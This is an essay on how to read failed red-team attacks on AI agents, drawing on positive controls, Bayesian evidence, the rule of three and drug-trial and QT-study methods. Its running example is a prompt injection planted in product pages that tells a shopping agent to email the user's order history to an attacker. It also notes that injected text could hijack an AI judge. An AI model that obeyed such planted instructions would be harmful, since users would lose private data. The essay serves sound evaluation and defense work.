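# Positive controls in red-teaming: when a failed attack is evidence of robustness

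## Why a failed attack is ambiguous

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it, to find its flaws before somebody else does. In AI the target is usually a language model or an agent, which is a language model with tools that let it browse the web, read files, send email or spend money. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but a failed attack is much harder to interpret because it can have several causes, only some of which relate to how safe the target is.

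Suppose a company has built an agent that researches purchases. A user asks it to compare coffee machines, and the agent opens product pages, reads them and writes up an answer. A red team plants a paragraph in those pages, addressed to any AI that reads it, with an instruction to email the user's order history to an outside address. The team makes 200 attempts, and none succeeds. The company would like to announce that its agent resisted 200 attacks. Perhaps it did, but the same 200 blanks could have come about in at least five ways:

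- The model read the planted paragraph, did not treat it as an order and carried on with the user's request.
- A guard, meaning a separate classifier that screens text on its way into or out of the main model, blocked the paragraph before the model saw it.
- The agent never read that part of the page. The tool that fetches pages may have cut them off after the first few thousand words, or the agent may have answered from the search results without opening anything.
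- The agent could not have carried out the instruction. It had no email tool, or no access to the order history, or it was too clumsy to chain the two steps together.
- The agent did send the email and the scorer missed it.

More than one of these can happen in the same test. A guard might have stopped 90 of the attempts and the page reader might have dropped another 60, which leaves 50 in which the model faced the attack on its own. Some runs may also have crashed. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a timeout or a failed delivery does not show resistance. Their benchmark, *GreyZone*, grades automated red-teaming tools on the violations they can cause in real applications. They argue that when a test finds no violation, it is unclear whether the agent resisted or the tool never exercised a weakness.

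It matters in practice which explanation is right. If the model ignored the paragraph, similar attacks will probably keep failing. If the page reader cut the paragraph off, an update that fetches longer pages will let the attack through without any change to the model. If the agent tried to obey the attacker but wasn't capable enough, it may become less secure as it becomes more useful. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, a test environment for agents that handle untrusted data, that a model which does badly at ordinary tasks often fails at the attacker's task too, even when the injected text has influenced it. If the scorer missed the email, the attack succeeded and the attacker already has the order history.

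The defended model is whatever model or pipeline the company says is resistant, with all its safeguards in place, so whether the guard's blocks count depends on the company's claim. If the claim is about the whole product, a blocked attack counts as a successful defense, but if it is about the language model inside, a blocked attack provides no evidence either way.

### Channels, jailbreaks and injections

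NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines red-teaming in its glossary as a "structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Under that definition, a failed attack is easy to interpret, because it means the team looked for a flaw and did not find one. It is harder to interpret when red-teaming is used to measure safety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about what can go wrong, but that people increasingly use it to produce numbers and argue from them that one system is safer than another. Someone who reports a zero is then making a claim about the system, not just reporting that the team found no flaws.

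An attack channel is the route by which the attacker's content reaches the model, such as a user's message, a web page, the output of a tool or an image. Agents have many channels because they work in a loop. The model receives a request, calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next call. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the agent's inputs by how far its builders can trust them. The developer's standing instructions and the user's request are trusted, tool results are untrusted, and reference databases and training data fall in between. All of these inputs can influence the agent, and the prompts and tool results share one running text in which only textual markers separate instructions from data.

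A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and the person typing it is the attacker. Prompt injection, in the sense that matters most for agents, means instructions planted in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The person typing is then usually the victim and may never see the instructions. NIST's glossary similarly treats a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, and indirect prompt injection as an attack through an outside resource that the model consumes. However, both NIST and Debenedetti and colleagues also recognize a direct form of prompt injection, in which the user's own input overrides the developer's instructions.

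A failed jailbreak has fewer possible explanations than a failed prompt injection. Testers enter a jailbreak directly as a prompt, so they seldom have to wonder whether it arrived. A guard may still have blocked it, the model may have tried to comply without knowing the answer, or the scorer may have erred. An injected instruction has no effect until the agent encounters it, and then depends on the agent's tools to do any harm.

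### How testers compute a success rate

The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, or ASR. For $n$ attempts it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i$$

where $J_i$ is 1 if the scorer counts attempt $i$ as a success and 0 if not. The scorer, often called a judge, may be a person, a program that searches the output for a phrase, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the criterion it stands in for. What the testers care about is whether the undesirable thing happened. What they record is whether the judge decided that it did, and the judge is often a poor substitute.

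The success rate can also depend heavily on what is counted. Debenedetti and colleagues count cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker goal. Their simulated office has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 cases, and three other environments bring the total to 629. When they try several attacks on each case, they sometimes count the attacker as successful on that case if any one of the attacks works. If the 200 attempts on the shopping agent were ten wordings on each of 20 pages, one stolen order history would give a rate of 0.5% by attempts and 5% by pages. A result of zero is the same under either count, which may be part of why it looks so reliable.

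Good scorers check what the agent did rather than what it wrote in its final answer. In one *GreyZone* scenario, the attacker plays a third-party seller who posts a product review to make a shopper's agent email the shopper's account details to that seller. The scoring program checks the outgoing mail for real customer data. A scorer that read only the final answer could miss the theft, since the agent may finish with a product comparison that doesn't mention the email. Language models are also risky scorers here, and Debenedetti and colleagues avoid them because an injected instruction strong enough to take over the agent might also take over the judge. The judge would then be most likely to miss the strongest attacks.

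Under the formula, $J_i$ is 1 only if the text arrives, the guard lets it through, the model acts on it, the tools work and the scorer detects the result. If any of these steps fails, $J_i$ is 0, and the zero looks the same whichever step it was. A successful attack, such as one email containing a real order history, is therefore enough to show that the channel works, with no supporting experiment. A failed attack doesn't show which step failed, and repeating it may not help much, because a page reader that drops the planted paragraph once can drop it 200 times.

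An apparently successful attack still has to be verified. Zhou and colleagues note that an agent's statement that it has disclosed private information does not establish a leak; someone has to check that the information reached a person who should not have it. It is also possible, though less likely, that the agent would have done the same thing without the attack.

### Controls, and the line on a rapid test

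Laboratory scientists routinely handle this problem by running controls. A positive control is a test case where they expect an effect, used to check that the experiment can detect it. A negative control is a test case where they expect no effect, used to check that the experiment doesn't report one.

The rapid COVID-19 test is a familiar example. The US FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Approval Determination Decision Summary* describes how one such test, the BinaxNOW card, works. Liquid from a nasal swab soaks along a paper strip. Antibodies tagged with gold particles bind to any viral protein in the liquid, and a stripe of fixed antibodies catches them, forming a visible line. A second stripe, the control line, uses a different pair of molecules (chicken antibodies, and antibodies that bind to those) that don't depend on the virus. It should turn pink in every properly run test, whether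 or not the patient is infected. If it doesn't, the test is invalid, so a strip with no lines does not count as a negative result. The user then starts again with a new sample and a new card. The instructions for a home test, the *Status™ COVID-19 Antigen Rapid Test for Home Use*, contain the same rule.

The control line shows that the liquid flowed and carried the reagents along, but it cannot show that the strip would have detected the virus, because the line forms without any viral protein. The BinaxNOW kit therefore includes a swab coated with viral protein, which the user processes like a patient's swab but with eight drops of reagent instead of six. The kit also includes a negative control swab. If either swab gives the wrong result, the user must not test patients or report their results.

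Even then a valid negative can be wrong. The instructions for the *Status* test warn that a badly taken nasal sample may give an inaccurate result, and that a negative does not rule out infection. Testing the coated swab does not show whether a nasal sample was taken properly, because the coated swab never goes into a nose.

Most of this applies to the shopping agent. A log entry showing that the planted paragraph reached the model's input serves as the control line. It rules out the possibility that the agent never read the page, but it doesn't show whether the paragraph could have influenced any model or whether the scorer would have detected a theft. A negative control is easy to set up by running the same pages without the planted paragraph and checking that the scorer counts no thefts. An equivalent of the coated swab is harder to arrange because it requires a model that should fall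 for the attack.

### The susceptible baseline

A susceptible baseline is a model that the testers expect to give way to the attack, and that they run through the same test as the defended model. It might be an older model, the company's own model with the safeguards switched off, or a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Developers do keep models of this last kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an unreleased version of Google's Gemini without safety training, and counts a jailbreak as successful only if it draws out an answer at least as harmful as the one that version gives. The paper uses the model to set a threshold for harm, not as a positive control, though the same kind of model can serve both purposes.

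Suppose the red team swaps a baseline of this sort into the shopping agent, keeps the pages, tools and scorer the same, and sees the agent email the order history in 60 of 200 attempts. The team has then established channel viability, which means that content sent through the channel can change the measured behavior of at least one relevant model in the test as it was run. "Measured" means that the scorer must record the change. "Relevant" excludes a toy model that follows any instruction it reads, and "as it was run" excludes demonstrations on other pages or with other tools.

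The baseline agent had 60 thefts, so the company's result of zero on the defended agent looks much more like resistance. The page reader, the email tool and the scorer all worked in the baseline run, so they are unlikely to explain the failures, provided the two models used them in the same way. But the defended model may open fewer pages or read less of them. And if the testers removed a guard along with the model's own training, they still do not know whether the guard or the training stopped the attacks.

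If the baseline also shows 0 of 200, either some part of the test does not work or the attack is too weak to succeed even against a model that the testers expected to be vulnerable. In both cases, any agent would have done about as well on this test as the defended one.

The coffee-machine case is a reason to require testers to show that an attack can affect a weakened or undefended model before they count a defended model's resistance as evidence. But someone has to find or build that baseline and run everything twice, and logs plus a hand check of the scorer may settle some of the same doubts with less work. A strict requirement also seems too strong, because two hundred failures through an unproven channel are still some evidence, if only that this attack does not easily succeed against the system as it stood. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same test would have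 found nothing in a system that was in fact vulnerable.

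## How much a run of failed attacks can show

A vulnerable agent can get through 200 attacks without a theft in two ways. Either something in the test was broken, so that no attempt could have succeeded, or the test worked and the attack missed 200 times. Let $v$ be the probability that the channel was open, meaning that planted text could reach a model and that the scorer would have counted the resulting theft. Let $q$ be the probability that a single attempt succeeds against a vulnerable model when the channel is open. After $n$ attempts,

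$$P(\text{no success in } n \text{ attempts} \mid \text{vulnerable}) = (1-v) + v(1-q)^n$$

The first term is the chance that the channel was closed, so that every attempt fails regardless of the model. The second is the chance that the channel was open and every attempt still failed. Extra attempts shrink the second term toward zero but do not change the first, so the total never falls below $1-v$.

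A robust model, if it never gives way, produces no successes with probability 1, whether the channel is open or closed. The likelihood ratio in favor of robustness, which is how many times more probable the result is for a robust model than for a vulnerable one, is therefore

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{1}{(1-v) + v(1-q)^n} \le \frac{1}{1-v}$$

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the model is robust by this ratio gives the odds after the test. With $v = 0.5$, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even after a million failed attempts. It would be smaller still if attacks sometimes succeeded against a robust model.

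Suppose a red team thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is vulnerable, and that a vulnerable model would give way to 2% of attempts, so $q = 0.02$. With $n = 200$, the chance that every attempt fails against a vulnerable model through an open channel is $0.98^{200}$, or about 0.018. If $v = 0.5$, all 200 attempts would fail against a vulnerable model about 51% of the time, the likelihood ratio is just under 2, and the probability that the model is vulnerable falls to about 34%. If $v = 0.98$, they would all fail less than 4% of the time, the ratio is about 27, and the probability falls to about 4%. The table gives the same probability for other numbers of failures.

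| Failed attempts | $v = 0.5$ | $v = 0.8$ | $v = 0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| 100 | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| 200 | 34% | 18% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 33% | 17% | 2% |

At 20 attempts the columns hardly differ, because an attack that works one time in fifty would probably fail all 20 times anyway. By 200 attempts, the state of the channel matters far more than the number of attempts. With $v = 0.5$, running another 1,800 attempts adds less than half a percentage point.

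The failures are also evidence that the test itself did not work. If the state of the channel is independent of whether the model is vulnerable, 200 failures in the $v = 0.5$ case raise the probability that the channel was closed from 50% to 66%. Almost all the remaining probability that the model is vulnerable comes from the case where the channel was closed.

The team cannot work out $v$ from the failed attempts alone. They have to judge how likely it is that the page reader, the tools and the scorer all worked, and the most direct way to raise $v$ is to run the attacks on a susceptible baseline. After 60 verified thefts in 200 attempts on the baseline, the team knows the channel was open in that run, and $1-v$ falls to the chance that the defended model's run differed in a way that mattered.

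Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a similar floor in estimates of catastrophic risk, with the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. An expert who calculates a tiny probability of disaster assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in that argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the calculated probability is suspect. In red-teaming, the tiny probability is $(1-q)^n$. After 2,000 attempts it is about 3 in a billion billion, which matters little if there is a 2% chance that the page reader dropped the planted text.

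Even odds may also be too favorable to the defense. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) argue that evaluators should start by assuming a defense is not robust, since stronger attacks have later broken most published defenses for image classifiers. A team that starts 90% sure that its model is vulnerable should still be 82% sure after 200 failures if $v = 0.5$, but only 25% sure if $v = 0.98$.

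### Attempts that fail together

The term $(1-q)^n$ assumes that attempts are independent if the channel is open, so one failure doesn't change the probability that the next attempt will fail. The formula also assumes that the channel is either open for every attempt or closed for every attempt.

Testers need this distinction to decide whether a fault affects $q$ or $v$. If the page reader drops half the pages at random, the fault lowers $q$ from 0.02 to 0.01. If the rest of the test works, 200 failures then lower the probability that the model is vulnerable from 50% to 12%, and more failures lower it further. If there is instead a 50% chance that the page reader drops every planted paragraph, the fault affects $v$, and the probability levels off at about a third however many attempts fail.

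Correlation among the attempts is harder to notice. If the 200 attempts were ten wordings on each of 20 pages, an agent that ignores one wording on a page may well ignore the other nine. If the ten always succeed or fail together, the team has made only 20 independent attempts, and with $v = 0.98$ the probability that the model is vulnerable is 40% rather than 4%. The right figure for most real tests is probably between the two.

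*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) discusses an extreme case of this in safety software. Software failures are deterministic, so an input that causes a failure once will always cause it, and by the same reasoning a tester learns nothing by repeating an input that passed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a prompt provides a little information, but 200 runs of one paragraph on one page still mostly test that paragraph on that page.

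A red team that rewrites its attack after each failure breaks the independence assumption in a different way. Its later attempts should be stronger than its earlier ones, so no single $q$ describes them all. A run of 200 such failures may therefore be better evidence of robustness than the formula suggests, but it still cannot reduce the total below $1-v$.

### The rule of three

A team that doesn't want to guess at $q$ or $v$ can ask a more modest question, which is how high the success rate in its test could be, given that it saw no successes. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

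$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all $n$ independent attempts at an attack fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 attempts, the bound is 1.5%, and any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 discussion of the rule. A long-used radiological contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so on this evidence alone the new one could be a good deal worse. A bound of 1.5% on an attack's success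 rate is not very reassuring either. If the true rate were that high, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

The rate $p$ applies only to the test as the team ran it, with those wordings and pages and that agent, page reader and scorer. If the page reader cut off every planted paragraph, the true rate is zero and the bound of 1.5% is correct, but the model never saw the attack, so the bound is not evidence that the model is robust. If the scorer misses half of all thefts, the bound on the rate of real thefts is 3%. These 200 attempts do not bound the success rate of a different attack.

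Nuclear engineers use the same kind of bound and state the assumptions it requires. Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions in IEC 61508, an international functional safety standard. The test cases must follow the same distribution as the demands the system will meet in operation, the runs must be independent, and an adequate mechanism must detect any failure. There must also be more than 100 test cases and no failures. At the Sizewell B power station in England, engineers put the final version of the computerized protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim, with 99% confidence, that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. They could tell fairly easily whether each test had passed, because every simulated fault should shut the reactor down.

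A red team will find it hard to match the distribution of demands a system faces in operation. Pump failures and coolant leaks do not adapt to the protection system, but attackers look for whatever the defense misses and may use nothing like the attack in the test.

### What a company can claim from a zero

A company that finds no successful attacks in its tests may claim that its agent is safe from this attack in this setting, that its defense is the reason, or that the model would also resist the attack in other settings. Each claim needs different evidence.

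Failed attacks can show that a product is safe from this attack in this setting without a positive control, provided the test matches deployment. If the live product uses the same page reader and the page reader always drops the planted paragraph, customers' order histories are safe from that paragraph, even though the model did nothing to stop it. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, write that the normal way to interpret a long run of passed tests is to make the tests as much like real operation as possible and infer reliability from the results. The company still needs some evidence that the scorer works, because a bad scorer can miss a theft. Bertolino and Strigini warn that automated checks usually test conditions that a correct result must meet but a wrong one may also meet. The company also has to drop the claim, or test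 again, when somebody changes the page reader.

To credit the defense, the company needs to compare results with the defense on and off. If the channel was closed, the agent would have scored zero either way, so the zero is not evidence of what the defense did. The company cannot rule this out without a positive control. Even if the channel was open, the model might have resisted the attacks without the defense.

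Without a positive control, the claim that the model would resist attacks in other settings is also unsupported. If the success rate was zero only because the page was cut off, that result will not carry over to an agent with a different page reader. Showing that the attack could reach the model is necessary but far from enough, because another setting may have other channels and stronger attacks. The same caution applies when a company compares its 0% with a rival's 5% from a different test. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly.

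### Severe testing and the Bayesian reply

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments, because most trials are too small to find one. They describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation in its own report showed that it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference if one existed, yet the researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The trial lacked what drug regulators call assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference of the relevant size if there is one. A significance threshold of 5% also produces a positive result about 5% of the time when there is no difference, so the null result was about equally probable whether or not a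 difference existed, and it provided almost no evidence on the question.

Misreadings of this kind can do harm. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which had statistically significant results. The pooled results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but the weak individual results had long delayed recognition of their value.

In a general account of evidence, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) argues that data that agree with a claim are "bad evidence, no test" if the method had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have found it false if it were false. Mayo calls that probability the severity of the test.

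Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, argue that a null result is evidence that an effect of a given size is absent only if the test would very probably have given a clearer sign of the effect had it been present. In their informal example, a person's weight shows no change on several well-calibrated scales, so one may infer that any gain is negligible, within the limits of the scales' sensitivity. A jammed scale would also show no change, but a positive control, such as putting a known weight on it, would reveal the fault.

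For the shopping agent, the probability that the test would have caught a vulnerable model is $v\,[1-(1-q)^n]$, or 49% with $v = 0.5$ and 96% with $v = 0.98$. This is one minus the probability in the first formula, so if we take it as the severity, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − severity). Mayo might well object to putting a number on $v$. On Mayo's account, a good result is only an "indication" of severity until someone has separately checked the assumptions behind the test. A run on a susceptible baseline is one such check.

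Bayesians count anything that should change the probability of a hypothesis as evidence, so they have a reason to think "no test" too strong. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if seeing something would raise a hypothesis's probability, not seeing it must lower that probability, because the original probability is a weighted average of the two possible results. A theft would raise the probability that the agent is vulnerable, so 200 attempts without a theft must lower it, though perhaps by very little. With $v = 0.05$, it falls from 50% to 49%. Mayo would call this bad evidence and a Bayesian would call it weak evidence, but the difference need not matter to a company deciding whether to release its agent.

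A more serious disagreement concerns Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios between two hypotheses. Mayo objects to them when the two hypotheses leave out other possibilities. Seeing one white swan is far more probable if 90% of swans are white than if all swans are black, but it does little to rule out any other percentage. The ratio of 27 for the shopping agent has this weakness, because it compares a robust model only with one that gives way 2% of the time. A model that gives way once in 1,000 attempts would have an 82% chance of getting through 200 attempts without a theft, even with the channel open. A Bayesian can answer by spreading the starting probability over many possible rates, but the result then depends on how it is spread. Winkler and colleagues found that for the 167 patients, starting distributions that statisticians commonly regard as neutral gave 95% upper limits from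 almost zero to 1.8%.

The two sides also differ over selective reporting. Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts through each of eight open channels, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one channel shows no successes is 13%, against 1.8% for a channel the team picked in advance. On Mayo's approach, this counts against a report that features only the channel with no successes. On the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept, the evidence about that channel comes only from its own 200 attempts, however the team chose it. But a Bayesian judging the whole agent would still ask for the other seven results.

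In practice, both sides would ask the red team how often its test would have caught a vulnerable model, and both would rather see 50 attempts on a susceptible baseline than another 1,000 through an unproven channel. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, describes a use for null results from tests that were never likely to find much. Geologists who study the distant past reason from missing evidence even though they seldom had good grounds to expect any. Brewer argues that this is legitimate because it helps them begin investigating related hypotheses. For a red team, those hypotheses would be the other possible causes of its failures.

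## How drug trials and resistance tests show they could have seen an effect

Drug regulators often have to judge whether a study that found no effect could have detected one. Many of their rules come from ICH, an international council where regulators and drug companies agree on guidelines for agencies such as the FDA to adopt. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) contains the general principles, which are based on assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a real difference.

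If patients on a new drug do better than patients on a placebo, then unless the result was a fluke, the trial had assay sensitivity, meaning it could distinguish a drug that works from one that doesn't. If they do no better, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have detected one that does. Similarly, a successful attack on the shopping agent shows that the test could find a weakness, but a failed attack could mean either that the agent is robust or that the test could not have exposed a weakness.

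### Showing that a new drug is as good as an old one

When an existing treatment prevents death or permanent injury, it is generally unethical to give some patients a placebo instead, so companies often compare the new drug with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the company tries to show that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the margin.

Suppose an antibiotic has reliably cured at least 15 percentage points more patients than placebo in past trials. A company tests a new drug against it and sets a non-inferiority margin of 10 points. The old drug cures 80% of patients and the new one 79%, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 5 points better. This excludes a deficit of 10 points, so the new drug is non-inferior. If the old drug had its usual advantage of at least 15 points in this trial, the new one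 should beat placebo by at least 8.

But the trial had no placebo group, so it doesn't show that the old drug was better than a placebo this time. If most of the patients had a viral infection, about 80% might have recovered whatever they took, and the two drugs would look alike because neither did any good. A company that treats non-inferiority as proof that its drug works is relying on evidence from outside the trial.

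FDA asks the company for historical evidence that trials of similar design regularly told effective treatments from ineffective ones, ideally evidence that the old drug reliably beat placebo. The company also has to show that it conducted the new trial well enough to tell them apart too. The history also limits the margin, which cannot be larger than the smallest effect that the old drug reliably has. Companies usually choose a smaller margin, since a new drug that keeps only a small part of the old one's benefit is a poor substitute.

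All of this assumes that the old drug still has the effect it once had. That may no longer be true if doctors diagnose the disease differently or give better treatment alongside the drug. The results sometimes show signs of this, such as an unusually high or low cure rate on the old drug. A red team makes the same assumption when it reports that an attack failed and cites last year's successes as proof that the attack works.

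A trial has to be run well because many ordinary problems make two treatments look more alike than they are. Patients skip their pills, take other medicines, recover without help or turn out not to have the disease. Staff who know that every patient is getting an active drug may lean toward recording a normal blood pressure. In a trial meant to show that a drug beats placebo, these problems hurt the company, so it works hard to avoid them. In a non-inferiority trial they can help the company, and FDA warns that it may then have a much weaker reason to prevent them. Problems that only add noise still hurt, because they widen the confidence interval. The incentive problem is worse for a company that tests its own AI agent, because a page reader that drops the planted paragraph makes the attack fail, which is the result the company wants.

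Some conditions lack this historical evidence. Effective drugs often fail to beat placebo in well-run trials of depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies, among others, because the placebo patients improve a lot or the drug's effect is small or variable. FDA accepts that the standard drugs work, since many good trials of each have shown an effect, but nobody can say in advance that a particular trial will detect it. For these conditions, finding that a new drug matches an old one doesn't show whether the new drug works, so the company has to show that its drug is better than the placebo or treatment it is compared with.

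The more often antidepressant trials miss a working drug, the less a failed trial proves. If they miss it half the time, a failure is only about twice as likely for a useless drug as for a working one, because a useless drug would fail to beat placebo about 97.5% of the time at the usual threshold. That evidence is about as weak as the evidence from 200 failed attacks through a channel that had an even chance of being closed.

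### Trials with three arms

A three-arm trial does not depend on results from earlier trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug, a known drug or a placebo. Comparing the known drug with the placebo shows whether this trial, with these patients, could detect a drug that works.

| Known drug against placebo | New drug against placebo | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Both drugs work |
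| Better | No better | The trial could detect a working drug, so the new one is probably ineffective or weaker |
| No better | No better | The trial missed a drug known to work, so it is poor evidence about the new one |
| No better | Better | The new drug works, and the trial has shown its sensitivity by finding that out |

For a red team, a susceptible baseline takes the place of the known drug, and clean pages take the place of the placebo. Red teams face fewer ethical problems than drug researchers, who must ask whether they may leave sick people untreated in a placebo group. No customer is harmed when a weak agent emails a made-up order history to a test address.

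A trial that detects the effect of a strong known drug may still miss the effect of a weak one. ICH worked out how to handle this problem for one side effect.

### The thorough QT study

When a company runs a trial to show that a drug lacks some side effect, it hopes for a null result. Such a trial has the same weakness as a non-inferiority trial, and the FDA advises ordinarily including a treatment that does cause the side effect.

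The QT interval is a stretch of an electrocardiogram (ECG) that covers the electrical activation and recovery of the heart's lower chambers. Some drugs delay the recovery and lengthen the interval. This can lead to torsade de pointes, a dangerous fast rhythm that sometimes turns into ventricular fibrillation and kills the patient. Several drugs have left the market because of it. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, therefore recommends that companies check most new drugs for the effect, typically in a single dedicated trial called the thorough QT study. It usually runs as follows:

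1. The company recruits healthy volunteers and gives them four treatments, which *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015) lists as the proposed dose of the new drug, a higher dose, a placebo and a positive control. Either each volunteer takes all four in turn, with breaks between them, or separate groups take one each.
2. Staff record ECGs at set times after each dose, including the times around the drug's peak concentration in the blood. Readers who do not know which treatment a volunteer took measure the QT interval and correct it for heart rate, which gives the QTc.
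3. For each time point, statisticians subtract the average change on placebo from the average change on the drug. They then take the largest of these differences.
4. If the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds (ms), the study is negative.

The limit comes from experience with earlier drugs. Drugs that lengthen the average interval by about 5 ms or less do not appear to cause torsade. An upper bound below 10 ms gives reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 ms. After a negative study, the company can nearly always rely on routine ECGs in its later trials. A positive study leads to closer monitoring, though it doesn't mean the drug is dangerous.

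The 10 ms limit protects against small or noisy studies, because noise widens the interval and makes the drug more likely to fail, but it doesn't protect against a fault that shrinks the measured effect. If half the volunteers secretly skipped their capsules, a drug that adds 12 ms would seem to add 6, and the interval's upper bound might well fall below 10. The rule of three has the same weakness. The QT study uses a positive control to detect such faults.

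### What the positive control has to show

The usual control is moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens the QT interval. E14 does not name it, but Täubel, Ferber and colleagues (2015), in *Single Doses up to 800 mg of E-52862 Do Not Prolong*, describe it as the most common choice, with well-documented effects. The control is accepted only if it meets two conditions, given in answer 3.1 of FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), a set of questions and answers that supplements the original guideline.

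The control must lengthen the interval by a statistically significant amount, meaning that the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is above zero. This shows that the study can detect an increase. The company must also show that the study can detect an increase of about 5 ms, the size that worries regulators. It can use a control whose effect is clearly greater than 5 ms, with a lower bound above 5 ms. Or it can use a control whose effect is close to 5 ms, with a lower bound above zero, if it has a fairly precise estimate of the control's usual effect.

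A control with a very large effect is easier to detect, so detecting it is weaker evidence that the study could have detected a small effect. If the control's peak effect is too large, FDA suggests checking whether the study still detects the effect at other times, when it has faded to about 5 ms.

The control's effect should also be about its usual size and rise and fall at about the usual times. Suppose a control normally adds 12 ms, but a study measures an increase of only 6 ms, with a lower bound of 4 ms. The study might also have measured 6 ms for a new drug that really adds 12. An underestimate like this puts the whole study in doubt, even though the control's effect was statistically significant.

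Both points apply to the shopping agent. Suppose the baseline obeys the planted paragraph in 195 of 200 attempts, but the scorer catches only one theft in ten. The team would record about 20 thefts and correctly conclude that the channel is open. Now suppose the defended agent obeys in 2% of attempts. The same scorer would record thefts in only 0.2% of attempts, and the chance of recording none in 200 would be $0.998^{200}$, or about 67%. A baseline that is this easy to attack can therefore leave a scorer fault unnoticed, even though the fault matters a great deal when the team tests a mostly robust agent. The team could find the fault if it knew that this baseline usually obeys about 195 times, because 20 would then look far too low.

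Volunteers can know they are taking the control. FDA considers it sufficient that the ECG readers don't know, and that staff follow the same procedures for dosing, blood samples and ECGs as for the drug and the placebo. A red team can likewise hide from any human or AI judge whether a given log came from the baseline or the defended agent.

Positive controls have also helped regulators accept new equipment. Continuous 12-lead recorders largely replaced the older ECG carts in thorough QT studies without a formal validation process, because they performed well in studies that included a positive control. A red team that switches to a new automated scorer could similarly check whether the scorer still finds the baseline's thefts.

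### When a company can leave the control out

Thorough QT studies are expensive, so companies have looked for ways to get the same information from trials they run anyway. The main alternative is concentration-response analysis. Analysts relate the change in QTc to the drug's concentration in the blood, using data from all doses, instead of comparing drug and placebo at each time point. The data may come from the first trials in humans, which often include very high doses and often have no positive control.

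ICH revised its rule for these cases in answer 5.1, dated June 2026 and published by FDA in October 2026. Under the revised rule, a separate positive control "would not be necessary" if either of two conditions holds. Both conditions refer to the "high clinical exposure". This is the average peak concentration of the drug when patients take the maximum dose for long enough to reach a steady level, under whatever circumstance raises the concentration most, such as kidney disease or an interaction with another drug.

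Under the first condition, the company has data at a sufficient multiple of the high clinical exposure, commonly twice. The second condition covers drugs that were tested at the high clinical exposure but could not be tested far enough above it, perhaps because volunteers could not tolerate more. The company must then justify why it didn't test higher doses, and laboratory and animal studies must indicate a low risk. The first condition is the same as in ICH's *E14/S7B Q&As* from February 2022. The revision changed the second, which used to specify a test on the hERG channel (a heart-cell channel that many QT-lengthening drugs block) and an animal study. It now refers to a testing strategy that depends on the type of drug, and it allows approved alternatives.

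The high-exposure exception makes sense if a drug's effect grows with its concentration. A drug that adds 10 ms at the highest exposure a patient is likely to reach should add considerably more at twice that exposure, so even a fairly insensitive study should detect it. However, doubling the dose does not help if the study would miss an effect of any size. If someone randomly mixed up the placebo and drug labels on the recordings, the drug would look harmless at every dose. This is presumably one reason FDA asks for as much quality control in these analyses as in a dedicated study. Similarly, planting a red team's paragraph in ten places instead of one helps if the agent skims, but not if the page reader strips out every copy.

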